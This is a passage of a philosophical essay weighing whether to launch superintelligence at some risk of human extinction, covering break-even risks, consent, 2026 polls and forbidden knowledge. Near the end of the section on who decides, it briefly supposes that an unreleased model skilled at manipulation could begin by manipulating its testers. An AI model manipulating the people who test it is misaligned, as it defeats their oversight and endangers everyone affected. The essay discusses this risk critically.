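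Some people are also suspicious of the numbers. Häggström notes that with Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people on Earth, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means ten billion expected deaths, instead of the 8,000 we get by counting only people alive today. Estimates that include space settlement or simulated minds are so large that even a 10<sup>-30</sup> risk could mean trillions of expected deaths. This is the problem of tiny probabilities again, and it hardly affects a risk of 10%.

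Häggström thinks longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, has much in its favour. But he now considers it "an impractical detour" when arguing against dangerous AI, because the people at risk include his readers and their families. This may be good advice for persuading the public, but it gives up the most direct reply to Bostrom, because on Bostrom's figures those readers and families would gain on average from the gamble.

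### A little weight for later people

Philosophers have not found a theory that avoids all these difficulties, and many people will want to give later lives some weight without giving them full weight. Suppose that humanity will last a million years at its present size unless the launch kills everyone, and that superintelligence would do nothing for later generations. Let *w* be the weight given to a year of a later person's life, compared with a year of life for someone alive now. For each person now alive, refusing is worth 40 + 1,000,000*w* years, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + 1,000,000*w*), where *x* is the risk of extinction. The break-even risk is therefore

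1,360 / (1,400 + 1,000,000*w*).

| Weight of a later person's year | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| 0.1% | 57% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| The same as a living person's | 0.14% |

Someone who thinks a living person matters a hundred times as much as a possible one would therefore refuse a 15% risk. But these figures depend on the assumption that superintelligence does nothing for later people. If it made their lives twice as good, the break-even risk would never fall below 50%, however much weight they were given. In a now-or-never choice, the technology's effect on later generations can matter more than the weight they are given.

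It takes even less concern for the future to favour waiting. In the earlier example, a century's delay took 1,080 expected years from each living person and gave later generations 190,000 for each person now living. Anyone who values a year of a later person's life at more than about 0.6% of a year of their own would therefore favour the delay.

### Living without successors

People can also have reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on counting possible people. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* presents an argument by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after one's own death. He imagines someone who will live out a normal life but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. He thinks she would lose interest in much of what she now values. If she were a cancer researcher, for example, she might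 see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone.

In a second case, which Scheffler took from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects people would find this just as devastating. Yet people are calm about knowing that everyone now alive will one day be dead. He concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to people than their own, because its loss would do more to stop them from valuing anything else.

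Scheffler's view is a good reply to Bostrom's remark that everyone will die if nobody builds superintelligence. People have always known that they and everyone they know will die, and they have still managed to live well. If Scheffler is right, this is partly because they expected others to come after them, and the gamble on superintelligence puts that at risk.

Scheffler may overstate how much people would lose. The philosopher Susan Wolf replied that people facing the end might still find reason to comfort and care for one another. Much of what people enjoy, such as a meal with friends, doesn't depend on whether anyone will be alive in the next century. Few people are demoralised by the fact that humanity will end eventually, perhaps because it is so far off.

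It is also unclear how Scheffler's argument applies to a sudden disaster. He describes people who know that nobody will come after them, but if superintelligence killed everyone in an afternoon, nobody would live with that knowledge. The argument applies more directly to a slow decline, or to the years before a launch if people believed the risk was high.

Scheffler's argument also would not rule out the gamble if the end of humanity were simply one more loss to each person. Someone with 40 years left would refuse a 10% risk only if that loss were as bad for her, on top of her own death, as losing about 12,200 years of life, which is nine times what she could gain from near-immortality. Some parents and some patriots care that much about what outlives them, and for them the argument would be decisive at 10%. For most others, it would lower the acceptable risk, but not to zero.

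Near-immortality could also make people depend less on successors. A researcher with 1,400 years ahead of her could finish the work herself. Scheffler would not find this comforting, because he argued in the same lectures that people need limited lives to value things as they do.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

Frick contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that more happy people would live. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something valuable is to sustain it. This second reason doesn't depend on how many people there are. Someone who values tigers, for instance, wants the species to survive but doesn't have to think that every extra tiger improves the world.

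Frick's account explains why Parfit's second war is so much worse than his first without relying on the happiness of trillions. It also explains why people might object to a gamble that is good on average. A museum that owned the only painting by a great artist would not bet it, even at excellent odds, because its job is to look after the painting.

But museums do lend paintings, accepting a small risk so that more people can see them, and most people would let a masterpiece burn to save a child. Final value is a strong reason to preserve something, but other strong reasons can outweigh it. Saving eight billion lives would be a much better reason to take a risk than a good bet would. Frick's account doesn't supply a number, so two people who accept it could have very different Faust parameters.

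Delaying the launch of superintelligence by a century would not reduce the value of humanity, since humanity would exist throughout. Someone who cared only about sustaining humanity would keep waiting as long as each year of safety work reduced the extinction risk from a launch by more than that year's other dangers added. In a now-or-never choice, though, the same person might favour an early launch if humanity were unlikely to survive without superintelligence.

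What would be lost also depends on what counts as humanity. The essay *‘Humanity’* observes that people often talk about humanity as if it were a corporate body, separate from the individuals in it, and that Frick leaves open what its survival would involve. Eight billion people who lived for centuries and had few children would surely still be humanity. It is less clear whether the robots that Moravec expected to replace us would be, even if they remembered Shakespeare. Someone who thought they would be could view a takeover by machines as a succession, whereas Joy would view it as a loss.

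### What each person could object to

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version, thought people could object only on behalf of themselves or another individual. Nobody may add up small complaints from many people to outweigh a large complaint from one.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies this test to four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and possibly traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because people who are never born have no complaint and the loss of civilisation counts only if it is a loss to someone. If everyone freely decided to have no more children and was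 content with the result, a contractualist would find little to criticise.

Contractualists can object to a launch because its failure would kill existing people, but they must also consider the complaints of people whom a refusal would harm. A man of eighty might have nine years left, and a woman of twenty might have sixty. At a 10% risk of extinction, launching would give each of them 1,260 expected years, so even the woman would gain enormously if she wanted a very long life. If she wanted only her sixty years, she would lose six of them on average from a launch and gain nothing, while the man would lose more than 1,200 expected years from a refusal. His complaint is much stronger if only the size of their losses counts.

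Contractualism therefore protects humanity less than one might expect from a theory that lets each person object. Like Bostrom's 2026 paper, it excludes the loss of later generations, and it may give the strongest claim to people who are about to die. But the woman can also argue that if the launch fails, the people who chose it will have killed her, whereas if nobody launches, the man will die of old age. Contractualists can treat being killed as a more serious complaint than not being rescued, and on that basis she could reasonably reject a risk that his lost centuries would otherwise justify.

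## Who may take such a risk on behalf of everyone?

A surgeon needs a patient's consent before a dangerous operation, which risks only her own life. A company that launched superintelligence would risk eight billion lives, and nobody has asked those people for their consent. Even if each of them would gain on average from the gamble, it doesn't follow that somebody else may take it for them. A doctor who drugs an unwilling man and gives him a bypass wrongs him even if the operation succeeds.

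### Consent and the veto

In medicine, informed consent means that the doctor explains the risks and the patient is free to refuse. Häggström thinks it seems immoral, at first glance, for the head of an AI company to put him at risk of death without his informed consent. But he grants that informed consent is hard to apply to large projects, a point he takes from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone affected has a veto, a single refusal stops the project, so hardly anyone could build a railway or a power station. Without a veto, some people bear a risk they haven't agreed to. Hansson won't call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

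Superintelligence makes the problem worse because nobody can move away from a risk of extinction, the way someone who distrusts a dam can move out of the valley. Some people would also refuse whatever the odds, so giving everyone a veto would block a launch with a one-in-a-billion risk as well as one with a 50% risk.

Häggström falls back on collective consent, which he thinks would require election campaigns centred on the risk from AI and voters who understood that risk. In 2025 he saw neither. By the autumn of 2026, AI had entered American politics, partly through data centres. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections, but a vote cast over data centres hardly counts as consent to a risk of extinction.

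After Bostrom's paper appeared, Häggström wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and he saw "a shockingly elitist mindset" in Bostrom's silence on the subject. Bostrom does write that nobody fully controls the timing, and that his models do not on their own imply any particular policy. That is a reasonable limit on a calculation, but it gives anyone who wants to act on the result no guidance about whose consent to seek.

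A solid majority would be very hard to get. If that means 60% of humanity, 4.8 billion people would have to say yes, and the largest election ever, India's in 2024, drew about 640 million voters. Nearly 30% of people are under 18, so unless parents could answer for their children, about six in seven adults would have to agree. Many adults also live under governments that don't hold free elections. Even a perfectly run American referendum would consult only about 4% of humanity, although American companies are among those closest to building the technology.

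A majority may not be enough either. If 60 patients on a ward of 100 voted for everyone to have a risky operation, no surgeon would think she could operate on the other 40. Democracies impose risks on people who lose votes, for example by building nuclear power stations or going to war, but the losers can usually campaign to reverse the decision. They couldn't do that after extinction. Many countries require more than a bare majority to change their constitutions because such changes are hard to undo, and the same reasoning supports a high threshold here.

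A high threshold also harms people. If 55% of people wanted to launch and the rule required 70%, the minority would decide that the majority must go on ageing. A defender of the rule can answer that ageing, not the minority, would kill those people. I think this justifies some bias towards refusal, but it is less convincing if the risk is very small and the people asking for the treatment are dying.

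### Everyday risks

Some people doubt that anyone needs permission to take such a risk. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people put one another at risk every day without asking. A driver may run somebody over, and a person who stops to chat may pass on the flu. He concludes that risking other people's lives can't be wrong in itself. In his view, anyone who replies that some risks are too large has already accepted that only consequences matter.

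He is right that people can't ask permission for every risk. But someone can care about the size of a risk without thinking that only consequences matter. The law allows driving but punishes drunk driving. Americans admit to driving drunk roughly 127 million times a year, and about 12,000 people die in the crashes, or about one death per 10,000 drives. More than half of the dead are the drunk drivers themselves, so the risk to others is lower still. Most people think that risk is too high to impose on strangers just to get home, and few of them have a general theory of consequences.

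Some of the numbers support Decker, however. Traffic kills about 40,000 of America's 340 million people each year, or 0.012%. A 1% risk of extinction therefore gives each person about the same chance of being killed as 85 years of American traffic, and a 10% risk about the same as 850 years. People accept the 85-year risk for the convenience of cars, and near-immortality would be a far greater benefit.

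People tolerate traffic partly because they share both its dangers and its benefits. In 2003, Hansson proposed a similar standard, that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ordinary driving can meet that standard. A launch might meet it for a woman who wanted a very long life and was sure to get the treatment, but not for her neighbour if he was content with 80 years or could never afford the treatment. So although people may impose some everyday risks without consent, a company may still need consent for a launch.

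Decker's own view of death also weakens his case. Like Epicurus, he thinks death does not harm the dead. If that is right, there is much less reason to want immortality, the benefit that is supposed to justify the risk.

### The old, the young and the poor

People's interests differ most when the gain is modest. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years, and a failed one would kill everyone immediately. A man of 85 with five years left would have 25 if it worked, so his break-even risk is 1 − 5/25, or 80%. A woman of 25 with 60 years left would have 80, so her break-even risk is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. At a 40% risk, a launch would raise his expected remaining life from 5 years to 15 and cut hers from 60 to 48.

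| Years left without the technology | Break-even risk if it adds 20 years | Break-even risk if it gives 1,400 years in all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% |

If the old and the young valued every year of life equally, the prospect of near-immortality would lead them to nearly agree on whether to launch, but they would still disagree about when. Suppose a launch today carried a 20% risk of extinction, and one in ten years' time would carry 5%. At present death rates, about 8% of people would die during the wait, after five years on average. Launching today would have given each of them 1,120 expected years, about 1,115 more than they would get by waiting. Everyone else would have ten years of ordinary life and then a 95% chance of 1,400 more, a gain of 220 expected years over launching today.

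For every 100 people, waiting would mean that eight lose about 8,900 years in total and 92 gain about 20,200 in total. Waiting therefore produces a net gain, but a planner who gave the losses of the old and sick more than about 2.3 times the weight of other people's gains would launch today.

Many philosophers and economists give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours speed, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and those who are old or dying can't wait for better odds. He considers the objection that people in poor countries might have a reason to prefer delay because they are younger on average. They still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because life expectancy at birth can be more than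 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest.

One objection to counting an 85-year-old man as badly off is that he has already lived longer than most people do. Bostrom replies with the case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who have the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. If years already lived counted against a person, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim, but Bostrom thinks the 20-year-old's claim is at least as strong. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, he expects these to be shortest for people who are now about 80, because the very oldest have already lived longer and the young can expect decades of medical progress. Giving priority to the worst off would then still favour the old, and so an earlier launch. He is less sure about poor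 countries, where many children die young.

The main weakness of this argument is that Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without a launch. If a launch failed, a six-year-old girl would have lived only six years, far fewer than someone who died of old age during a delay. Philosophers disagree about whether priority should go to the people with the worst prospects or to those who end up worst off. The second view gives a strong reason for caution, because almost 30% of the people killed in an extinction would be children. Delay would kill children as well, since nearly five million of the 62 million people who die each year are under five. But ordinary medicine, clean water and food could save most of them without risking anyone else's life.

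The argument from poverty also depends on who would get the treatment. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in 1996, yet in 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them. Suppose a poor man with 30 years left has a 10% chance of receiving a treatment that would add 20 years. A successful launch would raise his expected remaining life to 32 years, so his break-even risk is about 6%. For a richer man with 40 years left who was sure to get the treatment, it would be 33%. Unless the treatment reached the poor, giving them priority would be a reason to refuse the gamble.

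Bostrom thinks that the concern the old and the young have for each other roughly cancels out. He adds that if the interests of the old get extra weight, so does their concern for the young, which favours a slightly later launch. The effect could be larger than he suggests. In the example with a 40% risk and a gain of 20 years, the man of 85 gains ten expected years, but each grandchild with 60 years left loses twelve. If he has two grandchildren, he should refuse if he values a year of their lives at more than about 42% of a year of his own. A grandchild should accept for his sake only if she values his years more than her own.

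### What people say they would accept

No one seems to have run a representative survey on what risk of extinction people would accept for a much longer life. Decker believes that people now alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality, and Häggström is confident that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk, but neither has data.

On Kruger's website, *should we build asi*, visitors imagine a global vote on whether to build superintelligence, which would bring a 90% chance of utopia, with all diseases cured and lives as long as people want, and a 10% chance of extinction. The question presents the trade-off clearly, but people who go looking for such a website are unlikely to be typical, so even a large number of votes would be weak evidence of public opinion.

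Other pollsters have asked about the benefit and the danger separately. One blogger paid a polling company to ask Americans unusual questions online, and described the answers in *my hobby running deranged surveys*. In that survey, 66% said they would choose to live for ever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, and 14% said they would not. The 66% is about twice the share who wanted an indefinite life in Barnett and Helphrey's 2021 study, perhaps because this question promised health and the chance to reconsider. But only 35% thought developing such technology should be a top priority for humanity, and as many thought it should not.

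The blogger also asked about building superintelligent AI, which 6% thought was a good idea and 75% thought was a bad one. If the groups who answered the two questions were alike, at least 41% of Americans would like to live forever but oppose building the technology that might make it possible. Many of them have probably never connected the two. Each sample had only a few hundred people, and the polling company's terms of service barred the blogger from naming it.

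Larger polls in September 2026 showed widespread worry. A research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago interviewed 2,140 American adults. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. But 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, which leaves many voters who want a change with no obvious way to vote for it.

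Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over. Bostrom's analysis would predict this, since the young have more years to lose. But the finding only weakly supports his analysis, because young people may also be thinking about their jobs.

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. More people wanted companies to slow the development of powerful systems (47%) than to stop it until someone could evaluate their safety (30%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it, along with optimism about scientific advances.

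A poll of Americans by Public First for Politico in mid-September came closest to asking about the trade. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports the results in *大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). In the poll, 48% favoured pausing work on more advanced AI systems, while 31% thought development should continue because of the benefits. In a separate question, 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries if that made AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. Sputnik is a poor source to rely on alone, but its figure of 63% for people who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity is consistent with the "about two-thirds" in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

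We can't infer from this how people would answer if offered a cure for ageing. A patient can be terrified of an operation and still consent to it. The 31% who wanted to continue for the benefits may have been thinking of better software or cheaper goods. People's fear of death isn't evidence that they would accept the gamble either, because they may expect to live longer by some safer means or may care more about their children.

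A useful survey would ask different groups about different levels of risk, such as 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%, with near-immortality as the benefit for some groups and only greater wealth for others. It would ask people what they would accept for themselves and, separately, what they would allow a company to impose on everyone. It would also have to cover many countries, since nearly everyone in these polls was American.

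### Who decides at present

In practice, the decision belongs mainly to the leaders of a few AI companies and to governments that could restrain them. The companies' leaders know about the risk. In 2023, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us." That year he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

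Häggström suggests four reasons why AI company leaders go ahead anyway, though he admits that speculating about other people's minds is risky. They may think that someone else will build the technology if they don't. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". They may also believe that humanity will be safer if their own company gets there first. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. The other two reasons are a company culture of confidence that staff will solve the safety problems in time, and commercial pressure.

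One company's refusal would not remove the risk, so the argument that someone else will go ahead anyway has some force. But it is at least as good a reason to try to stop rivals as to race them. Häggström compares going ahead to taking more than one's share of a common pasture because the neighbours will do so anyway, and adds that explaining such behaviour does not excuse it.

None of his four reasons is that longer lives for people now alive are worth the risk. If he is right, the people taking the gamble were not persuaded by a calculation like Bostrom's, though they might find it a convenient justification. Häggström worries that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper as one. He also objects to how Amodei answers warnings of disaster. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about those systems turn out to be wrong.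 Häggström thinks that if laboratory work has given Amodei good reasons to expect a safe outcome, he owes everyone a detailed account of them. I agree, because people can't give informed consent to a risk when the reasons for thinking it acceptable are private.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to Ortutay and Sanders, some of those leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but President Trump has resisted one because he fears China would gain an advantage. People in the rest of the world didn't elect the officials and can't dismiss the executives on whom the choice largely depends.

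The companies' own employees are divided. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and a person can think a model unsafe to release without expecting it to kill everyone. But keeping such a model inside the company would not remove the danger. Häggström had already pointed out that staff must run a model to test it, and that a model good enough at manipulating people could begin with its testers. A surgeon whose own team doubted that an operation was safe would have to tell the patient before asking for consent, whereas the public learned of these employees' doubts from a journalist.

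## Can knowledge be too dangerous to seek?

Joy wanted people to give up dangerous machines and some of the knowledge behind them. Even if this were easy, it might be a mistake. Many people believe that knowledge is always worth having, however it is used.

### What inquiry is worth

Joy knew he was challenging an old and respected view, and he quoted the opening of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*: "All men by nature desire to know." Aristotle's evidence was that people enjoy looking at things even when they don't plan to act on what they see. Knowledge that people want for this reason has intrinsic value, meaning it is good for its own sake. For example, few people think astronomers wasted their time working out the age of the universe, even though their work cured no one. But people should sometimes resist their natural desires, and although Aristotle's remark shows that people lose something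 when they give up knowledge, it doesn't show how much they lose.

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, went further in a November 1945 speech to his former colleagues, which the laboratory republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He said a scientist must believe that knowledge of the world, and the power it gives, is "of intrinsic value to humanity", and must be willing to take the consequences.

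Oppenheimer treats knowledge and power as if they were good in the same way. Understanding why uranium splits may be good in itself, but the power to split it is good only if people use it well. He admitted in the speech that he and his colleagues had not learned very much, "in a deep sense", from making the bomb. If so, the intrinsic value of knowledge was a poor reason to make it. In August 1945, the inhabitants of Hiroshima and Nagasaki took most of the consequences.

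Later in the speech, Oppenheimer proposed that "no bombs be made" and that an international commission develop the peaceful uses of atomic energy. So he was willing to give up the weapon but not the knowledge behind it.

He also argued, without relying on intrinsic value, that no one who opened up a new field had ever been able to see its real fruits at the start. The biologist David Baltimore used the same idea in 1979 to argue against limits on basic research, and *IT Research and Development* (Weckert, 2001) examines his reasons. Baltimore coined the phrase "Error of Futurism" for the belief that anyone can predict the results of research well enough to decide what to restrict. Weckert gives the example of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who predicted that research on speech recognition could have no useful results. Speech recognition now helps people with disabilities to use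 computers. Baltimore added that forbidden knowledge might turn up anyway, in research on something else.

Harmful uses are just as hard to foresee. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy took comfort that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, which armies now use to encrypt their messages. Weckert replies to Baltimore that people have to act on uncertain predictions all the time, and he sees no reason to exempt research. He also says that a restriction can make a discovery less likely, even if it can't rule out someone making it elsewhere.

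### Dyson and Milton

In January 2001 the physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos on whether technology was out of control. Joy took an extreme position in favour of caution, so to keep the debate interesting the organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme one in favour of freedom. Dyson published a summary in The New York Review of Books in 2003. He was realistic about scientists' motives. Joy's essay had quoted him on the "technical arrogance" that overcomes people when they see what their minds can do.

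Dyson agreed that the dangers were real but objected to Joy's remedies, which by then included international control of some knowledge and an end to the pursuit of the most dangerous kinds. Dyson considered this censorship and answered it with *Areopagitica*, a speech the poet John Milton addressed to Parliament in 1644. Parliament had required printers to get a licence before publishing anything. Milton granted that books could be as dangerous as the dragon's teeth of legend, which grew into armed men when sown. He thought the authorities should watch books closely and punish the harmful ones "thereafter", once they had done damage, but should not stop them from being published.

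Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment". He thought the fear of books had been reasonable, because people were killing one another over religious doctrine and a printed idea was as hard to call back as an escaped microbe. England was still in civil war when Milton spoke, not just out of it as Dyson wrote, which makes Parliament's fear easier to understand.

Milton also argued that good and evil come from the same material, so a law that removes one removes the other. His argument fits genetics well. The novelist Robert Sawyer, replying to Joy in The Globe and Mail (2000), thought it unconscionable to tell a boy with leukaemia that genetic research was over. Yet Sawyer agreed with Joy about holding back work on thinking machines, which he didn't expect to care about improving human lives.

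The comparison with books is weaker for the worst dangers. Bromwich, in *Milton on Censorship*, explains that Milton thought people became virtuous by testing themselves against evil. A reader can consider a wicked book and reject it, but a virus can infect people whatever they think of it. It is also impossible to punish the experimenters afterwards if their experiment has killed everyone. A society misled by a bad book can still read a better one, although Dyson treats the two dangers as equally irreversible.

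Dyson doesn't mention that Milton himself would not tolerate Roman Catholicism, which Milton believed would destroy every other religion and every government if it could. Few readers today would agree with him about Catholics, but his principle that freedom need not extend to something that would end it for everyone is close to Joy's.

### Truth at any price

Joy writes that if open access to knowledge and its unlimited development put everyone in danger of extinction, common sense requires people to re-examine even their oldest beliefs about the value of knowledge. He applies this to his own work on software. He has always thought that more reliable software makes the world safer, but says he would be obliged to stop working on it if he came to believe the opposite.

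Joy cites Friedrich Nietzsche for support. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche argued that people's faith in science can't have come from a calculation of its usefulness, because experience constantly shows that wanting "truth at any price" is dangerous. Joy reads this as a warning, and adds that scientific truth may be a dangerous substitute for God. But Nietzsche was trying to explain where the faith came from. He thought it was a moral conviction inherited from Christianity, which he said he still shared, and he wasn't proposing that anyone stop research for safety's sake.

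The passage is still useful to Joy because it requires defenders of inquiry to say why they value it. If they value it for its cures and comforts, they also have to count its disasters, and should accept limits if the disasters would outweigh the benefits. If they value truth regardless of the consequences, they can ignore that calculation, but they need to explain why truth matters more than the lives of the people who might know it.

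In *Forbidden knowledge and other essays on the philosophy of cognition* (1987), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher treats knowledge as one good among others. Lekka-Kowalik, in *Are There Things Which We Should Not Know?*, shows why the intrinsic value of knowledge doesn't settle whether we should seek it. Even if truth is always good, some ways of reaching it may be impermissible. She imagines a researcher who wants to study how juries reach their verdicts. The topic is interesting and the jurors agree to let him watch, but his presence might change their decision, so he has to weigh truth against the risk that they convict an innocent person.

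The literary scholar Roger Shattuck was in the cockpit of a B-25 bomber that flew over Hiroshima days after the atomic attack, and according to Religion News Service, he had been troubled ever since by whether people have a duty not to know some things. In *Forbidden Knowledge* (1996), he criticises Faust and Frankenstein for their resolve to pass every limit on knowledge, even at the risk of harming others. But he doesn't recommend ignorance. One of his examples, described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Temptation*, is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song although it lured sailors to their deaths. He stopped his crew's ears and had them tie him to the mast, so he heard the song and survived. Shattuck says that knowledge in such stories is never simply evil, but that given what people are like, some of it is dangerous enough to need precautions.

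### Learning, publishing, building and using

Someone who wants limits might ask scientists not to learn something, not to publish it, not to build anything with it, or not to use what they build. Scientists can promise never to use a plague as a weapon without giving up any knowledge. Not publishing a discovery keeps it from most people but not everyone, and the knowledge is lost completely only if scientists decide not to learn it.

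*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is one example. A general idea can also be hazardous, since a capable engineer who knows that a fission bomb is possible can work out many of the details. Discussing facts that are already public can be harmful if it shows an enemy which of them matter. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention to information. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a retired intelligence officer, the book became a bestseller.

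All of these dangers depend on who finds out. Suppose a recipe would let anyone who knows it kill everyone, and each person who knows it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If five researchers know it, the yearly risk of extinction is one in 200,000. If a thousand people know it, the risk is 0.1%, and if a million do, it is 63%. On these assumptions, publication is much more dangerous than discovery. But even five researchers could leak the recipe, a risk they would avoid by never learning it.

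In 2012 two teams published experiments on H5N1, a bird flu that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. They had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. *H5N1 Avian Flu Research and the Ethics of Knowledge* describes opposition from scientists and policymakers who feared that terrorists would use the papers to make a weapon. Withholding the papers would have met that objection but not the fear that the virus might escape from the laboratory, because the researchers could learn whether such a virus was possible only by making one.

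Superintelligence raises the same difficulty. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom recommends pausing to study the finished system before launching it, but someone has to build the system first. Similarly, people who worried about particle colliders feared the collisions, not what physicists would learn from them. In such cases, an objection to the method can rule out seeking the knowledge, even if the knowledge itself would harm nobody.

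Knowledge can also be dangerous in itself, even if nobody misuses it. Lekka-Kowalik imagines an equation that gives the day on which a person will die, barring accident or disease. Once it was public, people could hardly avoid learning their own date, and some might find life unbearable. Rescher thought there might be knowledge that "people just cannot handle". Bostrom gives a gentler example of a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her arrives too late, she dies in peace. These harms are real, but they wouldn't kill everyone, and the death equation would have little relevance to people who no longer aged.

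The knowledge that Joy feared would kill people through its use. Weckert allows that the distinction between knowledge and its use may stop mattering when harmful use is almost certain and only preventing the knowledge would stop it. A recipe for extinction that needed no rare materials, large team or unusual skill would be such a case, but nobody has yet shown that one exists. Advanced AI still requires enormous data centres, so people can give up building it and keep most of what they know about it.

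### Would a lover of knowledge give some of it up?

Someone who valued nothing except knowledge might still have a reason to accept limits. Joy doesn't set the argument out, but it would support his conclusion:

1. Knowledge has great value, but no single discovery has infinite value.
2. Human extinction would end all further human knowledge.
3. Seeking certain knowledge adds to the risk of extinction.
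4. Therefore anyone who values knowledge should forgo a discovery if seeking it puts more knowledge at risk, on average, than it would add.

Let *k* be the value of everything else people will know if humanity survives, *v* the value of the new discovery, and *x* the extinction risk from seeking it. Forgoing the discovery is worth *k*, and seeking it is worth (1 − *x*) × (*k* + *v*). The break-even risk is therefore

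*v* / (*k* + *v*).

If the discovery is worth a thousandth as much as all other knowledge, a lover of knowledge should refuse any risk of extinction above about 0.1%. This is a good answer to Oppenheimer because it supports restraint even on his view of knowledge.

But the argument doesn't always favour restraint. Aaronson first defined his Faust parameter as the risk he would take for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and put his own at up to 2%. If he cared only about knowledge, a 2% risk would be reasonable as long as those answers were worth at least 1/49 as much as everything else people would ever know. They might well be worth more. If they were worth as much as all the rest, the break-even risk would be 50%.

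The break-even risk depends heavily on whether people could get the same answers later. Suppose they could learn them safely by waiting a century, and humanity would last a million years. By waiting, they would lose only a ten-thousandth of the time in which they could know the answers, so the break-even risk would fall from 50% to one in 20,000. The argument is therefore a much stronger case for delaying dangerous research than for never doing it. A seventy-year-old physicist might see no difference, since she would not live to learn the answers after a century's delay.

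The second premise holds if the danger is a plague, but it is less certain with superintelligence, which might kill everyone and continue scientific research. Someone who thought knowledge was equally valuable whoever had it might not mind that outcome. But Oppenheimer spoke of the value of knowledge to humanity, and most people who love knowledge presumably want humans to have it.

More seriously, the forgone knowledge might have prevented a different catastrophe. Joy quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan on imaginary civilisations that survive by setting limits on what they may do. In the same book, *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan pointed out that anyone who could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless one onto it. Giving up the technique would prevent that misuse but leave people defenceless against asteroids already on course to hit Earth. If research would lower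 the total risk of extinction, a lover of knowledge should pursue it even if the discovery itself were dull.

Asteroids also show that it is safer to learn some things before others. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids wider than a kilometre that come near the Earth, and none of them is due to hit it in the next century. Someone who wanted to cause a collision could do little with this catalogue unless they could also move an asteroid, and because of it everyone else can wait before developing that ability.

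The formula also needs a value for *v*, but nobody can know how valuable a discovery will be before making it. In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to produce elements of about the same weight. They found barium, which is little more than half as heavy, because the uranium had split. A committee looking for dangerous research to forbid that year would have had little reason to choose theirs.

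Limits therefore make most sense when people can already describe what they would learn and how it might kill them, as the flu researchers could. Weckert suggests a rule that fits this. Scientists would be free to investigate anything until someone made a plausible case that a line of research would probably cause harm. They would then have to stop until they had made a good case that it was safe. The rule would leave most research on ageing alone. It would probably halt work on superintelligence if a 5% or 10% chance of killing everyone were enough to make the case. However, Weckert refers to probable harm and does not say whether a small chance of enormous harm would count.

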